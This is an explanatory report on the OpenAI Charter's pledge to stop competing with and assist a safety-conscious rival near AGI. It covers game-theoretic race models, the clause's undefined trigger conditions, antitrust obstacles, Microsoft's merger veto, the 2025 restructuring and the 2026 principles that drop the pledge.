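# OpenAI's pledge to assist a rival close to AGI, and what its leaders have said about their lead

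## What the Charter promises and why

OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, published the OpenAI Charter in April 2018, a short statement of principles that contains an unusual promise. If another project that meets certain conditions comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI does, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping it. This promise is the assist clause, which other writers call "merge and assist" or "stop and assist". The clause can only matter if a rival is able to get ahead of OpenAI, so this report also covers what Sam Altman, its chief executive, has said about the company's lead.

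OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory (Fortune, 2026) and was still one in 2018. Its founders, among them Altman, Elon Musk and Greg Brockman, were worried about Google, which owned DeepMind, then the leading AI company. *Not for Private Gain* (Hedley, Gandhi, Calvin and colleagues, 2025), an open letter against OpenAI's later restructuring, quotes a May 2015 email in which Altman wrote that it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". By OpenAI's account, Musk wrote in early February 2018 that even attached to Tesla, his car company, the laboratory would have only a small chance of being a counterweight to Google. He left later that month, putting its probability of success at zero. A laboratory in that position had good reason to write down what it would do if someone else got close to AGI first, and it had less to give up by making the promise than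 a front-runner would have had.

### The text of the clause

OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Under this definition, a system qualifies by the work it can do better than people, and it need not be conscious or think as people do.

In the Charter's section on long-term safety, OpenAI says it worries that the last stretch of work on AGI could become a race "without time for adequate safety precautions". It therefore promises that if "a value-aligned, safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI before ...", it will "stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI leaves the specifics to case-by-case agreements but gives one example of a condition that would trigger the pledge: "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

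OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but it could assist a rival only if the rival wanted help, and the Charter doesn't describe what that help would be. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025), a legal study that cites the clause, lists ways that laboratories can cooperate in general. These range from testing each other's models and reporting accidents to each other, through pooling computing power for safety work, to building models together for safety evaluation. OpenAI could call any of these assistance, but they differ enormously in how much OpenAI would have to give up.

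### Why promise to help a rival

Suppose one developer is six months ahead of another, and both would like to spend a year testing their systems before finishing them. If the leader takes the year and the follower doesn't, the follower will finish first. So the leader tests for only a few weeks, the follower sees this and does the same, and the first system finished is one that neither company thinks is ready.

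Now suppose the follower has promised to stop competing and help once the leader gets close. If the leader believes the promise, it can spend the year on testing without fear of being overtaken. Otherwise it will still cut its testing short, even if the follower is sincere, because it acts on what it expects the follower to do.

How much belief is enough? Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, give a way to work it out. All three were at OpenAI at the time, and they cite the assist clause as an example of a step that companies might take against a harmful race. In their terms a developer cooperates if it keeps up an acceptable level of investment in safety, and defects if it does not. Let p be the probability that the leader assigns to the follower's cooperating. It is rational for the leader to cooperate when

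p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d

where a is the leader's payoff if both cooperate, b its payoff if it cooperates alone, c its payoff if it defects alone, and d its payoff if both defect. Askell and colleagues leave the letters open. Some invented numbers show how the rule behaves:

| Leader's payoff | Follower holds back | Follower rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Leader tests fully | 10 | 0 |
| Leader rushes | 8 | 4 |

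Here the leader does better by testing when 10p is greater than 8p + 4(1 − p), that is, when p is above two-thirds. A leader that thinks the follower is 50% likely to keep its promise expects 5 from testing and 6 from rushing, so it rushes. At 90%, it expects 9 from testing and 7.6 from rushing, so it tests.

A lot depends on the payoff of 8 for rushing past a rival that holds back. If it were 12, the leader would do better to rush at every value of p, and no promise to hold back would help, however credible. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by defecting whatever the other does. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) sets out the case for racing in this form and then disputes it, partly by arguing that racing makes opponents more likely to race as well. The "assisting" half of OpenAI's promise could change the answer even when rushing is worth 12. If the added staff and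 computing power raise the leader's payoff from joint restraint from 10 to 13, testing is again the better choice once p passes 80%. That only works if the leader would lose the help by rushing, which is a good reason for the clause to include the words "safety-conscious".

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) had earlier modelled the same problem with safety as a sliding scale. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's system then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own working system at 1, a rival's working system at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e is "enmity", or how much a team minds losing.

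Suppose both teams know that the leader's capability exceeds the follower's by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ, so winning is worth about s − Δ to the follower. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The follower has no reason to undercut the leader if s is at most Δ/e, so the leader chooses a safety level of Δ/e, or full safety if Δ/e is above 1. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity (e) of 1, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. The chance falls to 60% at an enmity of 0.5 and to zero at 0.2 or below.

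In these terms, OpenAI is announcing through the assist clause that it will behave as if it had almost no enmity towards a qualifying leader. The leader still has to believe this, because it sets its safety level by what it expects the follower to do. Armstrong and colleagues list merging into joint projects among the ways to reduce enmity, and they find that having fewer teams mostly reduces risk too. The clause could reduce both enmity and the number of teams. For five teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 0.5 and known to all, their formula gives an average disaster risk of about 92%. Either halving the enmity or cutting the number of teams to two lowers that to 83%. These percentages depend on the model's assumptions and are not forecasts, but they illustrate the direction of the effects.

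According to the same paper, when enmity between teams is at its highest, the race is more dangerous if they know each other's capabilities than if each knows only its own. This is awkward for the clause, because OpenAI cannot help the leader without knowing who leads, and that knowledge can make the race more dangerous among teams that don't trust each other's promises.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) builds on the Armstrong model to study another promise made in advance, to share the gains from AI. That promise requires a sacrifice from the winner, whereas the assist clause requires one from the follower, which must leave a race it might still win. A leader therefore has good reason to wonder whether the follower will keep its promise.

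In the more recent *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two profit-maximising firms that adjust their speed from moment to moment while safety advances at a fixed rate. Whenever the more capable firm gets ahead of safety, both risk a disaster that would end their profits. If that risk is low, both race. If it is high, all-out racing by both firms is no longer an equilibrium, and self-interest alone can slow the leader down. In between, racing and restraint are both equilibria, and each firm's best course depends on what it expects of the other. This suggests that a believed pledge would matter most in the middle range. Restraint in this model is weaker than what OpenAI promised, though. A firm that is behind keeps racing until it draws level, so a leader that pauses may lose its lead. Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can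 hide new capabilities for a while before deploying them.

The argument assumes that being first is very valuable. Askell and colleagues concede that it may not be, because latecomers can learn from the front-runner's research and mistakes. They add that AI development may be a perpetual race to stay ahead. A company in such a race would still feel pressure to hurry, but it would be much harder to say when anyone was close to the end.

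### Who wanted the clause

OpenAI presents the Charter as a strategy refined over two years, with feedback from many people inside and outside the organisation, and names no authors. The most specific evidence about the assist clause comes from Dario Amodei, who led safety work at OpenAI and now runs Anthropic, one of its chief rivals. Semafor reported in *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) that Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz drew on memos by Amodei and other staff for their long investigation of Altman, published in The New Yorker in April 2026. According to Tech Brew's summary, Amodei's notes show that he advocated a "merge and assist" clause in the Charter. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *OpenAI #16*, quotes a passage in which Amodei, during the negotiations over Microsoft's 2019 investment, gives Altman a ranked list of safety demands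 with preserving the clause at the very top.

These notes come from one participant, who has since become a competitor, but he took them while he still worked at OpenAI, before he had his own company to promote. They are decent evidence that Amodei pushed for the clause and cared about it more than about his other demands. It is less clear who wrote the clause's wording and whether anyone at OpenAI argued against it.

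In December 2018, Altman told the journalist Kara Swisher that, in writing the Charter, OpenAI had discussed what it would refuse to do however much money was at stake. He said it had published the result "so the public would hold us accountable". A company that breaks a published promise at least damages its reputation, so a rival has slightly more reason to rely on such a promise than on a private assurance.

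### The clause beside OpenAI's other principles

The promise makes more sense given how OpenAI defined its mission, which is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. OpenAI intends to try to build AGI itself, but it will also consider the mission fulfilled if "our work aids others to achieve this outcome". Brockman said on the Lex Fridman Podcast on April 3, 2019, in remarks that *Not for Private Gain* quotes, "The true mission isn't for OpenAI to build AGI." He also called the commitment to help a project that was further ahead really important, and said other serious developers needed to make similar ones. Every argument for the clause is weaker if only OpenAI makes the pledge. When OpenAI is ahead, its own pledge does not reduce the competitive pressure from the developers behind it.

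The Charter follows the assist clause with a principle of technical leadership. It says that to affect how AGI changes society, OpenAI "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", because policy work and safety advocacy would not be enough. *Not for Private Gain* reads the two principles as a ranking, in which OpenAI tries to build AGI but the mission comes first. It was part of a campaign to keep the nonprofit in control, but the Charter's text supports this reading. Technical leadership can also help OpenAI fulfill the assist clause, since a laboratory that has fallen years behind has little to offer a leader.

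Staying at the cutting edge and promising to assist a rival are harder to combine in practice. OpenAI continually needs investors and staff who want to win, but the assist clause would require those same people to give up the race at an unknown date. The clause also conflicts somewhat with the Charter's other principles. OpenAI undertakes to avoid uses of AGI that "unduly concentrate power", but a leader that took on its nearest competitor's staff and computers would become more powerful. OpenAI also expected safety and security concerns to reduce how much research it published. If rivals also published less, it would be harder for any of them to tell who was ahead.

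The race models sharpen the conflict with technical leadership. In the Armstrong model, with enmity at 1, the leader's safety level is 0.5 when a follower trails by 0.5, but only 0.1 when the follower trails by 0.1. Askell and colleagues also expect close front-runners to make cooperation harder, and they mention the assist clause as a possible response. If OpenAI kept to its leadership principle and still came second, it would be the kind of close competitor that pushes a leader to skimp on safety, unless the leader believed that OpenAI would keep its promise.

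## When the pledge would apply, and whether it can work

The assist clause can let a leading developer relax only if that developer knows when OpenAI would act on it. OpenAI named no judge in the Charter, so by default OpenAI decides whether a rival qualifies. It must interpret four conditions: the rival's project must be value-aligned, it must be safety-conscious, it must come close to AGI, and it must do so before OpenAI does.

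### The conditions

OpenAI did not specify whose values a "value-aligned" project must share. It most likely meant that the project should share OpenAI's own mission. Almost any developer can write a good mission statement, so better evidence would be who controls the project and whether it has ever given up money for its principles. Even with that evidence, reasonable people could disagree about, for example, a company that sells to the military.

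Safety-consciousness is easier to check, because outsiders can see whether a developer has delayed a model over safety concerns or reported its accidents. They may soon be able to check more at Anthropic. According to Oreskovic (2026), in *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*, Amodei announced in September 2026 that independent evaluators would get permanent, employee-level access there. It is harder to say how much safety is enough. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes as thezvi, credits Anthropic with a relatively strong safety culture that he still thinks is inadequate. If he is right, OpenAI could count Anthropic as safety-conscious for being more careful than its competitors, or decide that it isn't because it is not careful enough.

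Deciding whether a project "comes close" requires a forecast. OpenAI's example is a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years. That chance cannot be measured directly, so forecasters would have to estimate it from the trend in the rival's models, its computing power and its unreleased research, all of which the rival knows most about. They would also need to agree on what they were forecasting. The Charter defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work, whereas OpenAI described it in February 2023 as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". A system could meet one definition years before the other. "Success" could also mean either building AGI or building it safely.

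The phrase "before we do" requires OpenAI to compare the rival with itself. Suppose a rival's chance of success passes 50% in March, OpenAI's own chance passes 50% in June, and OpenAI then pulls ahead. OpenAI should have stopped competing in March if the phrase refers to who comes close first, but it may never have had to stop if the phrase refers to who will finish first. OpenAI knows more about its own chances than anyone else does, but it also has the strongest motive to judge them favorably.

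### Two rivals at 40%

Suppose two rivals of OpenAI each have an independent 40% chance of building AGI within two years. Neither meets the example condition. The chance that both fail is 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 64%. AGI within two years is then more likely than not, but OpenAI doesn't have to assist either rival. With a third such rival, the chance rises to 78%, and none of the three meets the condition.

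The chance that at least one of the two rivals succeeds depends on how closely their outcomes are linked. Developers use similar chips and methods, so they may well succeed or fail together. The chance would be only 40% if their outcomes were perfectly linked, and 80% if they could never both succeed. The true figure lies between these, but the gap in the clause remains over most of that range.

Now put OpenAI in the race, against a single rival:

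| OpenAI's chance | Rival's chance | At least one succeeds | Does the rival pass 50%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 64% | No |
| 30% | 55% | 69% | Yes, and it leads |
| 60% | 60% | 84% | Yes, but so does OpenAI |

The clause works well only in the middle row. When both companies have a 60% chance of success and are otherwise evenly matched, each has a 42% chance of finishing first, and the Charter doesn't specify which should help the other. If the rival had made the same promise and both companies considered only the 50% threshold, each would have to help the other.

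OpenAI could fix some of this without changing the clause, because the figure is only an example of a "typical" condition. It could decide that a 40% chance was enough, or consider the chance that any project in the field would succeed and assist whichever qualifying project was ahead. But OpenAI hasn't announced any such fix, so a rival can't count on one.

### What OpenAI would have to give up

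"Stop competing" could mean that OpenAI would stop training more capable models but keep selling the ones it has. Customers would keep their service for a while, but they would have less reason to stay as the leader's models improved. Investors who had paid for a chance at AGI would own part of a declining business. More strictly, the phrase could mean that OpenAI would also withdraw products that take revenue from the leader. In *AI & Antitrust*, a detailed legal study of the clause, Hua and Belfield (2021) accept that a company keeping such a promise might have to "effectively shut down or fundamentally change" its business, but they think the extreme risks of advanced AI can justify that.

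Assisting a rival is harder still. OpenAI could offer research and computing power, but it can't order its researchers to work for another company, and some of them might join a third developer and keep competing from there. The rival might also decline the help, because taking in hundreds of a competitor's staff near the end of a secret project could slow the work and leak its methods.

### Whether competition law would allow it

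The clause is a promise not to compete, and companies that agree not to compete usually break the law. Hua and Belfield analyse the clause under Article 101(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which bans agreements that restrict competition. The ban applies to American companies that do business in Europe, with fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover.

A promise that OpenAI makes and keeps on its own falls outside the ban, because there is no agreement. The ban could apply if other developers respond with clauses of their own. Regulators have treated public announcements as a way for competitors to reach an understanding, as when European officials investigated shipping lines that announced future price rises. Hua and Belfield therefore advise OpenAI not to contact competitors to persuade them to adopt the clause. Following that advice would prevent OpenAI from asking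 other developers for the matching commitments Brockman wanted, even though those commitments would make its own pledge most useful.

OpenAI could slow its research or move staff to safety work on its own, with little legal risk. Once it discussed the timing with the rival, or joined the rival's project, it would be making an agreement. Such agreements worry regulators most in conditions close to those the clause is meant for, when both companies could have finished alone, both are near launch, and the remaining competitors are weak.

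The companies could argue that their cooperation makes AI safer, since EU law exempts agreements whose benefits outweigh the harm. But they would have to prove that racing makes AI less safe, while competition lawyers generally assume that it produces better products. They would also have to leave real competition in place. Hua and Belfield call this a catch-22, because the more competition survives, the more likely the agreement is to be legal but the less it does to reduce racing. They suggest cooperating early, and moving the follower's researchers to safety work instead of closing its laboratory.

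American law would be no easier to satisfy. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that courts usually condemn agreements between competitors to limit output without hearing any justification. Even when courts consider a justification, safety is a weak defence. The Supreme Court rejected it in a case about engineers who had banned competitive bidding, calling their argument a "frontal assault" on the policy of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law. Felstead is writing about a pause by several companies, but an agreement under which OpenAI stopped work to help a competitor would raise much the same problem. He also notes that the measures that would make a pause credible, such as verification and penalties for cheating, are good evidence of an illegal agreement. Most of the problem would go away if Congress required developers to stop at set thresholds.

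In September 2026, four paying subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging an illegal agreement. The suit came within a week of Altman hinting that rival companies would soon announce a joint safety plan and Amodei publishing an essay that urged the industry to slow down together. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the plaintiffs do not object to companies slowing down individually. According to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman had said that OpenAI would not wait for one. The complaint includes both remarks.

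Whether AI companies need an exemption from antitrust law is disputed. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request for one a ruse, while the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) poses the matter to a panel of contributors as an open question. Under OpenAI's pledge, antitrust law is a serious obstacle to assisting a rival but only a small obstacle to no longer competing with it.

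### The argument since 2022

In August 2022, Jacob Hilton, then an OpenAI employee, cited the clause in *Common misconceptions about OpenAI* as evidence against the idea that OpenAI was unaware of the risks of racing. Altman had reviewed a draft. One reader replied that critics thought OpenAI knew about the danger and made it worse anyway. This seems right. The clause shows that OpenAI understood the problem in 2018, but it doesn't show how the company behaved afterwards. A former employee wrote in the same discussion that OpenAI had sped up AI development without adequately considering the downsides.

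Another reader thought that stopping at the last minute was much better than nothing, but could not see why the same worry didn't affect OpenAI's earlier decisions. The objection is that the trigger comes too late. By the time a rival has an even chance of finishing within two years, the companies may have raced for a decade, and they can't get that time back. If an unfinished project is equally likely to finish in each month, one that only just meets the condition has a 16% chance of finishing within six months and a 29% chance within a year. OpenAI and the leader could easily spend six months negotiating the "case-by-case agreements" that the Charter calls for.

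The best reply is that restraint is more useful late than early, because safety researchers learn more from systems that resemble the dangerous ones. A year of careful testing just before AGI might be as useful as several years of testing in 2018. OpenAI could also act before the two-year mark. These points show that stopping late has real value, though they don't explain why a company worried about a race should compete hard until then.

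The reader who raised the timing also asked how OpenAI would know that the odds had passed 50%, and suggested that the clause could instead apply whenever OpenAI would otherwise decide to start racing. OpenAI knows its own decisions, but a company that is already racing wouldn't face the decision to start, so this trigger would never occur.

In a February 2023 post on OpenAI's website, *Planning for AGI and beyond*, Altman cited the clause as part of a structure meant to align the company's incentives with a good outcome. He described it as being about "assisting other organizations to advance safety instead of racing with them". This wording is softer than the Charter's, because OpenAI could satisfy it by helping with a rival's safety research, whereas the Charter promises to assist the rival project itself.

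Scott Alexander's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* (2023) compared OpenAI's post to a hypothetical ExxonMobil statement promising to do everything environmentalists ask once climate change becomes a real threat. Alexander asked whether there is a single, noticeable point at which that happens, and whether an oil company would ever admit to having reached it. He called the pledge to assist a rival "a great start" but asked who decides whether a project has a better-than-even chance of success, what AGI means, and which projects are value-aligned and safety-conscious. He wanted OpenAI to publish firmer plans for what would trigger the commitment and what the company would then do, perhaps with outside experts, so that it could not change the criteria later.

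Alexander's questions contain two complaints. One is that OpenAI itself decides whether the pledge applies. If it announced that a rival was likely to reach AGI first, it would be telling its customers and investors that it was losing, so even an honest management would be slow to reach that conclusion. In OpenAI's defence, nobody else knows its research as well, and a public promise lets outsiders argue with its judgment. But OpenAI could show that research to outside experts in confidence and let them decide, so its knowledge is hardly a reason for it to make the decision itself.

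OpenAI has a better answer to the other complaint, that the pledge is vague. In 2018 nobody knew how AGI would be developed, and an exact test written then might have measured the wrong thing. Precise contracts about AGI are difficult even for companies with a lot of money at stake. Under a separate clause in their partnership, Microsoft was to lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, found that this clause appeared to end in April 2026. But uncertainty in 2018 doesn't excuse leaving the pledge's terms unchanged for years. OpenAI could have revised its test as it learned more, which is roughly what Alexander was asking for.

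Alexander also doubted that any developer could hold a lead. He wrote that Google, Facebook and Anthropic had language models comparable to OpenAI's within months. If he is right, there may never be a clear leader for OpenAI to assist. But the pledge may not need one, because when two careful developers are nearly level, it matters much more that one of them yields than which one does. OpenAI could simply pick. However, each company would prefer the other to yield, and a tie-break rule agreed in advance would be the kind of agreement that worries competition lawyers.

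In March 2026 an essay concluded from Altman's own timelines for AGI and a ranking of models that OpenAI should yield under the clause. That month Hilton also added a note to his 2022 post, withdrawing many of its claims and warning that OpenAI's leaders had a strong tendency to make misleading statements. A month later OpenAI published new principles that leave out the pledge to step aside, as index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version* reported.

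The essay's conclusion doesn't follow from its evidence. A forecast that AGI will arrive within two years is about the whole field unless the forecaster names a company. In the example of two rivals at 40%, such a forecast would probably be right even though no single project met the condition.

A chat ranking can't fill that gap. In these rankings, people typically compare two models' answers to the same prompt and vote for the one they prefer. On the usual rating scale, a 30-point lead means that voters prefer the higher model's answer about 54% of the time. That difference is real, but it reflects how much people like short answers, while the Charter's definition of AGI is about autonomous work. A model can also gain votes by being friendlier or better formatted. A ranking covers only models that the public can use, and Altman told Fortune in September 2026 that the most advanced ones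 were still unreleased. Above all, it puts models in order without showing how far any of them is from AGI, so the top model could be two years away or twenty.

Tests of long, independent work come closer to what the Charter describes. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that the length of software tasks AI can complete alone doubles roughly every four months, according to Felstead. At that rate, a developer four months behind would manage tasks half as long. If such tests showed one developer consistently ahead across many kinds of work, that would be fair evidence about the Charter's "before we do" condition. Anyone arguing that the developer was "close" to AGI would still need a forecast of when the trend reaches it.

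### The 2023 merger approach

OpenAI came closest to joining forces with a rival in November 2023, after its board fired Altman. The Information reported at the time that the board had approached Amodei about merging OpenAI with Anthropic, as part of an effort to persuade him to replace Altman. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder and then its chief scientist, later testified that Anthropic was initially excited, as Drew reported in *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition*. The talks soon collapsed. Sutskever blamed "practical obstacles", which the Marketing AI Institute thinks were probably the two companies' agreements with their investors.

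It is still unclear whose idea the merger was. Sutskever said Helen Toner, then a board member, had suggested it, and she publicly disputed his account. At a trial in May 2026, she confirmed that the board had discussed a merger, and Lopatto (2026) quotes her calling it "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options".

There is no sign that anyone invoked the assist clause, and its conditions don't fit the episode well. Anthropic had a fair claim to be safety-conscious, since Amodei had left OpenAI partly over concern that it was commercialising its technology too fast. But the board was looking for a chief executive, and nothing in the accounts suggests that it thought Anthropic was about to reach AGI first. The episode is better evidence about whether OpenAI could assist a rival in practice. Anthropic was willing to talk, and the deal still failed almost at once. If investor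 agreements were the reason, they would be a much bigger obstacle for companies worth many times more and close to AGI.

### Altman on Anthropic's safety

On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares were due to start trading, an interviewer asked Altman whether Anthropic's approach to developing AI was safe. He answered, "I don't know, and I think they also don't really know what we're doing" (Katz, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe*). He also said a "race dynamic in the fog of war" was bad and called for more caution.

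Altman had a commercial reason not to vouch for a competitor that day, so the remark is weak evidence about Anthropic, but it is better evidence about how the clause would work. If he meant it, the head of OpenAI could not tell whether one of its main rivals met the safety condition, more than eight years after OpenAI published the Charter. Under the clause, not knowing has the same effect as judging Anthropic unsafe, because OpenAI has to stop competing with a project and assist it only if it believes the project is safety-conscious. Anthropic's independent evaluators could provide some of the missing information if Anthropic let them share it with a competitor and the lawyers on both sides agreed.

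## Who could hold OpenAI to the pledge

If a rival met every condition of the assist clause and OpenAI kept competing anyway, the consequences would depend on the clause's legal status. If it is only a public statement, ignoring it would damage only OpenAI's reputation. If the directors have a duty to apply the clause, they would have to take it into account, though courts seldom overturn a business decision that directors made carefully and in good faith. A judge could order OpenAI to keep its promise only if somebody outside the company has a right to enforce it.

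In 2018 the clause was a public statement. Tyler Whitmer, a litigator who campaigned over OpenAI's later restructuring, told Wiblin (2025) in *Don’t believe OpenAI’s “nonprofit” spin* that the Charter was just "a thing on OpenAI's website" unless OpenAI put it into a document "with real legal grip".

### Microsoft's veto

In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit company, managed by the nonprofit, to raise money. *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*, a 2025 article, quotes the company's operating agreement, under which the mission and the Charter's principles "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit". The pledge is part of the Charter, so the people running the business had a duty to apply it.

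State attorneys general supervise charities, so those of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, could also take the nonprofit's directors to court for neglecting its mission. Not For Private Gain, the campaign behind the open letter of that name, described the directors' duty to the mission as legally enforceable. This arrangement probably gave the clause the strongest legal backing it has ever had.

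But Microsoft's investment that year gave it a say in whether OpenAI could keep the promise. Amodei had put the clause first among his safety demands, and Altman agreed to it. In June, as the deal was closing, Amodei found a new provision that let Microsoft block OpenAI from any merger. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," he recalled in The New Yorker's article, as quoted by thezvi. By this account, Altman denied that the provision existed, and Amodei read it aloud to him, then made a colleague confirm it. Altman told the magazine that he does not remember this.

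Amodei's version of the conversation is the only detailed one. But the provision was part of a written contract, which both companies could produce if he had misread it. Not remembering an argument about the provision is also a weaker answer than denying that the contract contained it.

A veto on mergers doesn't change the clause's wording, and OpenAI could still stop competing, share its safety research or lend computing power. But it could not merge with the leader unless Microsoft agreed, and Microsoft had invested in OpenAI partly to profit from its technology. In the earlier invented example, a leader could get 12 by rushing, and OpenAI's staff and computing power raised the value of joint restraint from 10 to 13. If those resources could reach the leader only through a merger, and Microsoft was as likely to block the merger as to allow it, joint restraint would be worth 11.5 on average,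 so the leader would do better to rush even if it trusted OpenAI completely.

How much of the promise the veto took away depends on what "assisting" means. If it includes merging, as in Amodei's phrase "merge and assist", 80% may be fair. The Charter doesn't mention a merger, though, and a narrower reading leaves more of the promise intact. It is unclear whether Microsoft kept the veto when the two companies renegotiated their partnership in October 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to provide OpenAI's cloud computing, while OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

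### The 2025 restructuring

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter also names a public purpose. The nonprofit would have become a minority shareholder and run charitable projects in areas such as health care and education. Campaigners objected, the attorneys general pressed for changes, and in May 2025 OpenAI said the nonprofit would keep control. OpenAI completed the restructuring on October 28, giving the nonprofit 26% of the shares, then worth about $130 billion, and the sole power to appoint the corporation's directors.

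Directors of a Delaware public benefit corporation must normally balance shareholders' interests against the public purpose. The attorneys general secured an exception for safety. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), OpenAI's directors may consider only the mission when they decide "safety and security issues", and a committee of the nonprofit's board can halt a model's release. On other matters, directors can weigh the mission against profit, so the Charter's principles no longer have the general precedence they had under the old operating agreement.

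Both states' agreements name the Charter. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists among OpenAI's commitments that the corporation will use the Charter's principles to carry out its mission. Under California's weaker wording, the public benefit corporation (PBC) "will publish" the Charter, which "describes the principles the PBC will use to execute the Mission". This clearly commits OpenAI to publishing the Charter, but it is arguable whether it also commits OpenAI to following it.

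Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), which Whitmer co-wrote, counts the assist clause as preserved, along with the rest of the Charter. It quotes an attorney in the Delaware office who called the Charter "one of the key concessions that we got". On the episode page for *OpenAI*, a November 2025 podcast interview with Whitmer, the producers at 80,000 Hours go too far in saying that the clause "remains binding". Whitmer says in the interview that he would have loved to see some of the Charter in the new corporation's certificate of incorporation, its founding legal document, but that OpenAI did not put it there. The statement also says that the clause would have to be in the certificate to bind the corporation legally.

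California's agreement contains no term about assisting a rival, and Delaware's summary of its conditions doesn't mention one either. The best argument that the safety language covers such assistance anyway comes from the Charter, where OpenAI placed the pledge under "Long-term safety" and justified it by the danger of a race without time for precautions. If continuing to race is a safety issue, the directors are not allowed to consider what stopping would cost the shareholders.

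However, the agreements describe the safety committee's work as overseeing how OpenAI develops and deploys its own models, which is very different from helping another company build AGI. Even if the directors accepted that the decision was about safety and considered only the mission, as their duty requires, they could still conclude in good faith that humanity would be better off if OpenAI built AGI first.

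The nonprofit has some power to act on the clause. Its committee could halt OpenAI's releases, which would achieve much of what "stop competing" requires. Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, testified at the trial of Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had twice formally requested delays to models, according to Not For Private Gain (2026).

Making OpenAI assist a rival would be harder. Under California's agreement, the corporation must give the nonprofit the research, models and staff that it reasonably needs for its mission, and if the two disagree, the nonprofit's board decides. In theory, the nonprofit could request those resources to help a rival. But any access to advanced research has to preserve the value of OpenAI's intellectual property, which would be difficult if the research went to a competitor. The nonprofit must also approve any sale of the corporation's material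 assets, so it could block a bad deal, but it would have more trouble forcing the corporation to make a good one.

All of this depends on directors willing to act against the business. As of September 2026, everyone on the nonprofit's board except Kolter also sat on the corporation's board. The agreements gave OpenAI a year to name a second director who would serve only the nonprofit, and after ten months it had not. Not For Private Gain also found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company.

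### Who could sue

The attorneys general of California and Delaware are the most plausible enforcers. California's can take a dispute over its agreement with OpenAI to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and Delaware's represents the nonprofit's beneficiaries, who are all of humanity. Either could also argue that the nonprofit's directors had breached their duties. To win a case about the assist clause, they would have to convince a judge that a rival had met conditions OpenAI never defined, and that no loyal director could have chosen to keep competing. A court might enforce OpenAI's promise to publish the Charter without ruling on the assist clause.

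The attorneys general have more practical ways to apply pressure. The nonprofit's board members must be available to meet with the California attorney general's office twice a year, and senior executives must be available four times a year. Officials could use those meetings to ask which rivals OpenAI considers close to AGI and what it would do about them.

Shareholders with at least 2% of the corporation could sue its directors for neglecting the mission. At the October 2025 valuation, a 2% stake was worth about $10 billion, and most investors with that much in OpenAI would not sue to make it stop competing. The nonprofit owns far more than 2%, but it can already replace the directors, so it would have little need to sue. As of May 2025, no court had ever held a Delaware public benefit corporation liable for failing to pursue its mission, according to *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney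 General*.

A rival that OpenAI failed to help would have no obvious claim of its own, since it is not a party to California's agreement. This is a serious weakness in a promise meant to reassure that rival. The rival would have to rely on state officials, who might have other priorities, to defend its interests.

California's agreement requires OpenAI to warn the attorney general 21 days before the nonprofit agrees to certain changes, including any change to the corporation's mission as stated in its "Delaware charter", meaning its certificate of incorporation. The list doesn't include changes to the OpenAI Charter, so OpenAI could rewrite the assist clause without giving this notice. Delaware receives advance notice of "significant changes in corporate governance", which may or may not cover such a rewrite.

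### The 2026 principles

Six months after the restructuring, OpenAI published a new statement of what it stands for. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, set out five: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. The assist clause isn't among them. The closest passage comes under resilience:

| | Charter, 2018 | *Our principles*, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of the wording | "we commit" | "We expect" |
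| When it applies | A qualifying project comes close to AGI before OpenAI | Serious alignment, safety or societal problems need solving |
| What OpenAI does | Stops competing and starts assisting | Collaborates before "proceeding further with our work" |
| With whom | The project that is ahead | Governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" |

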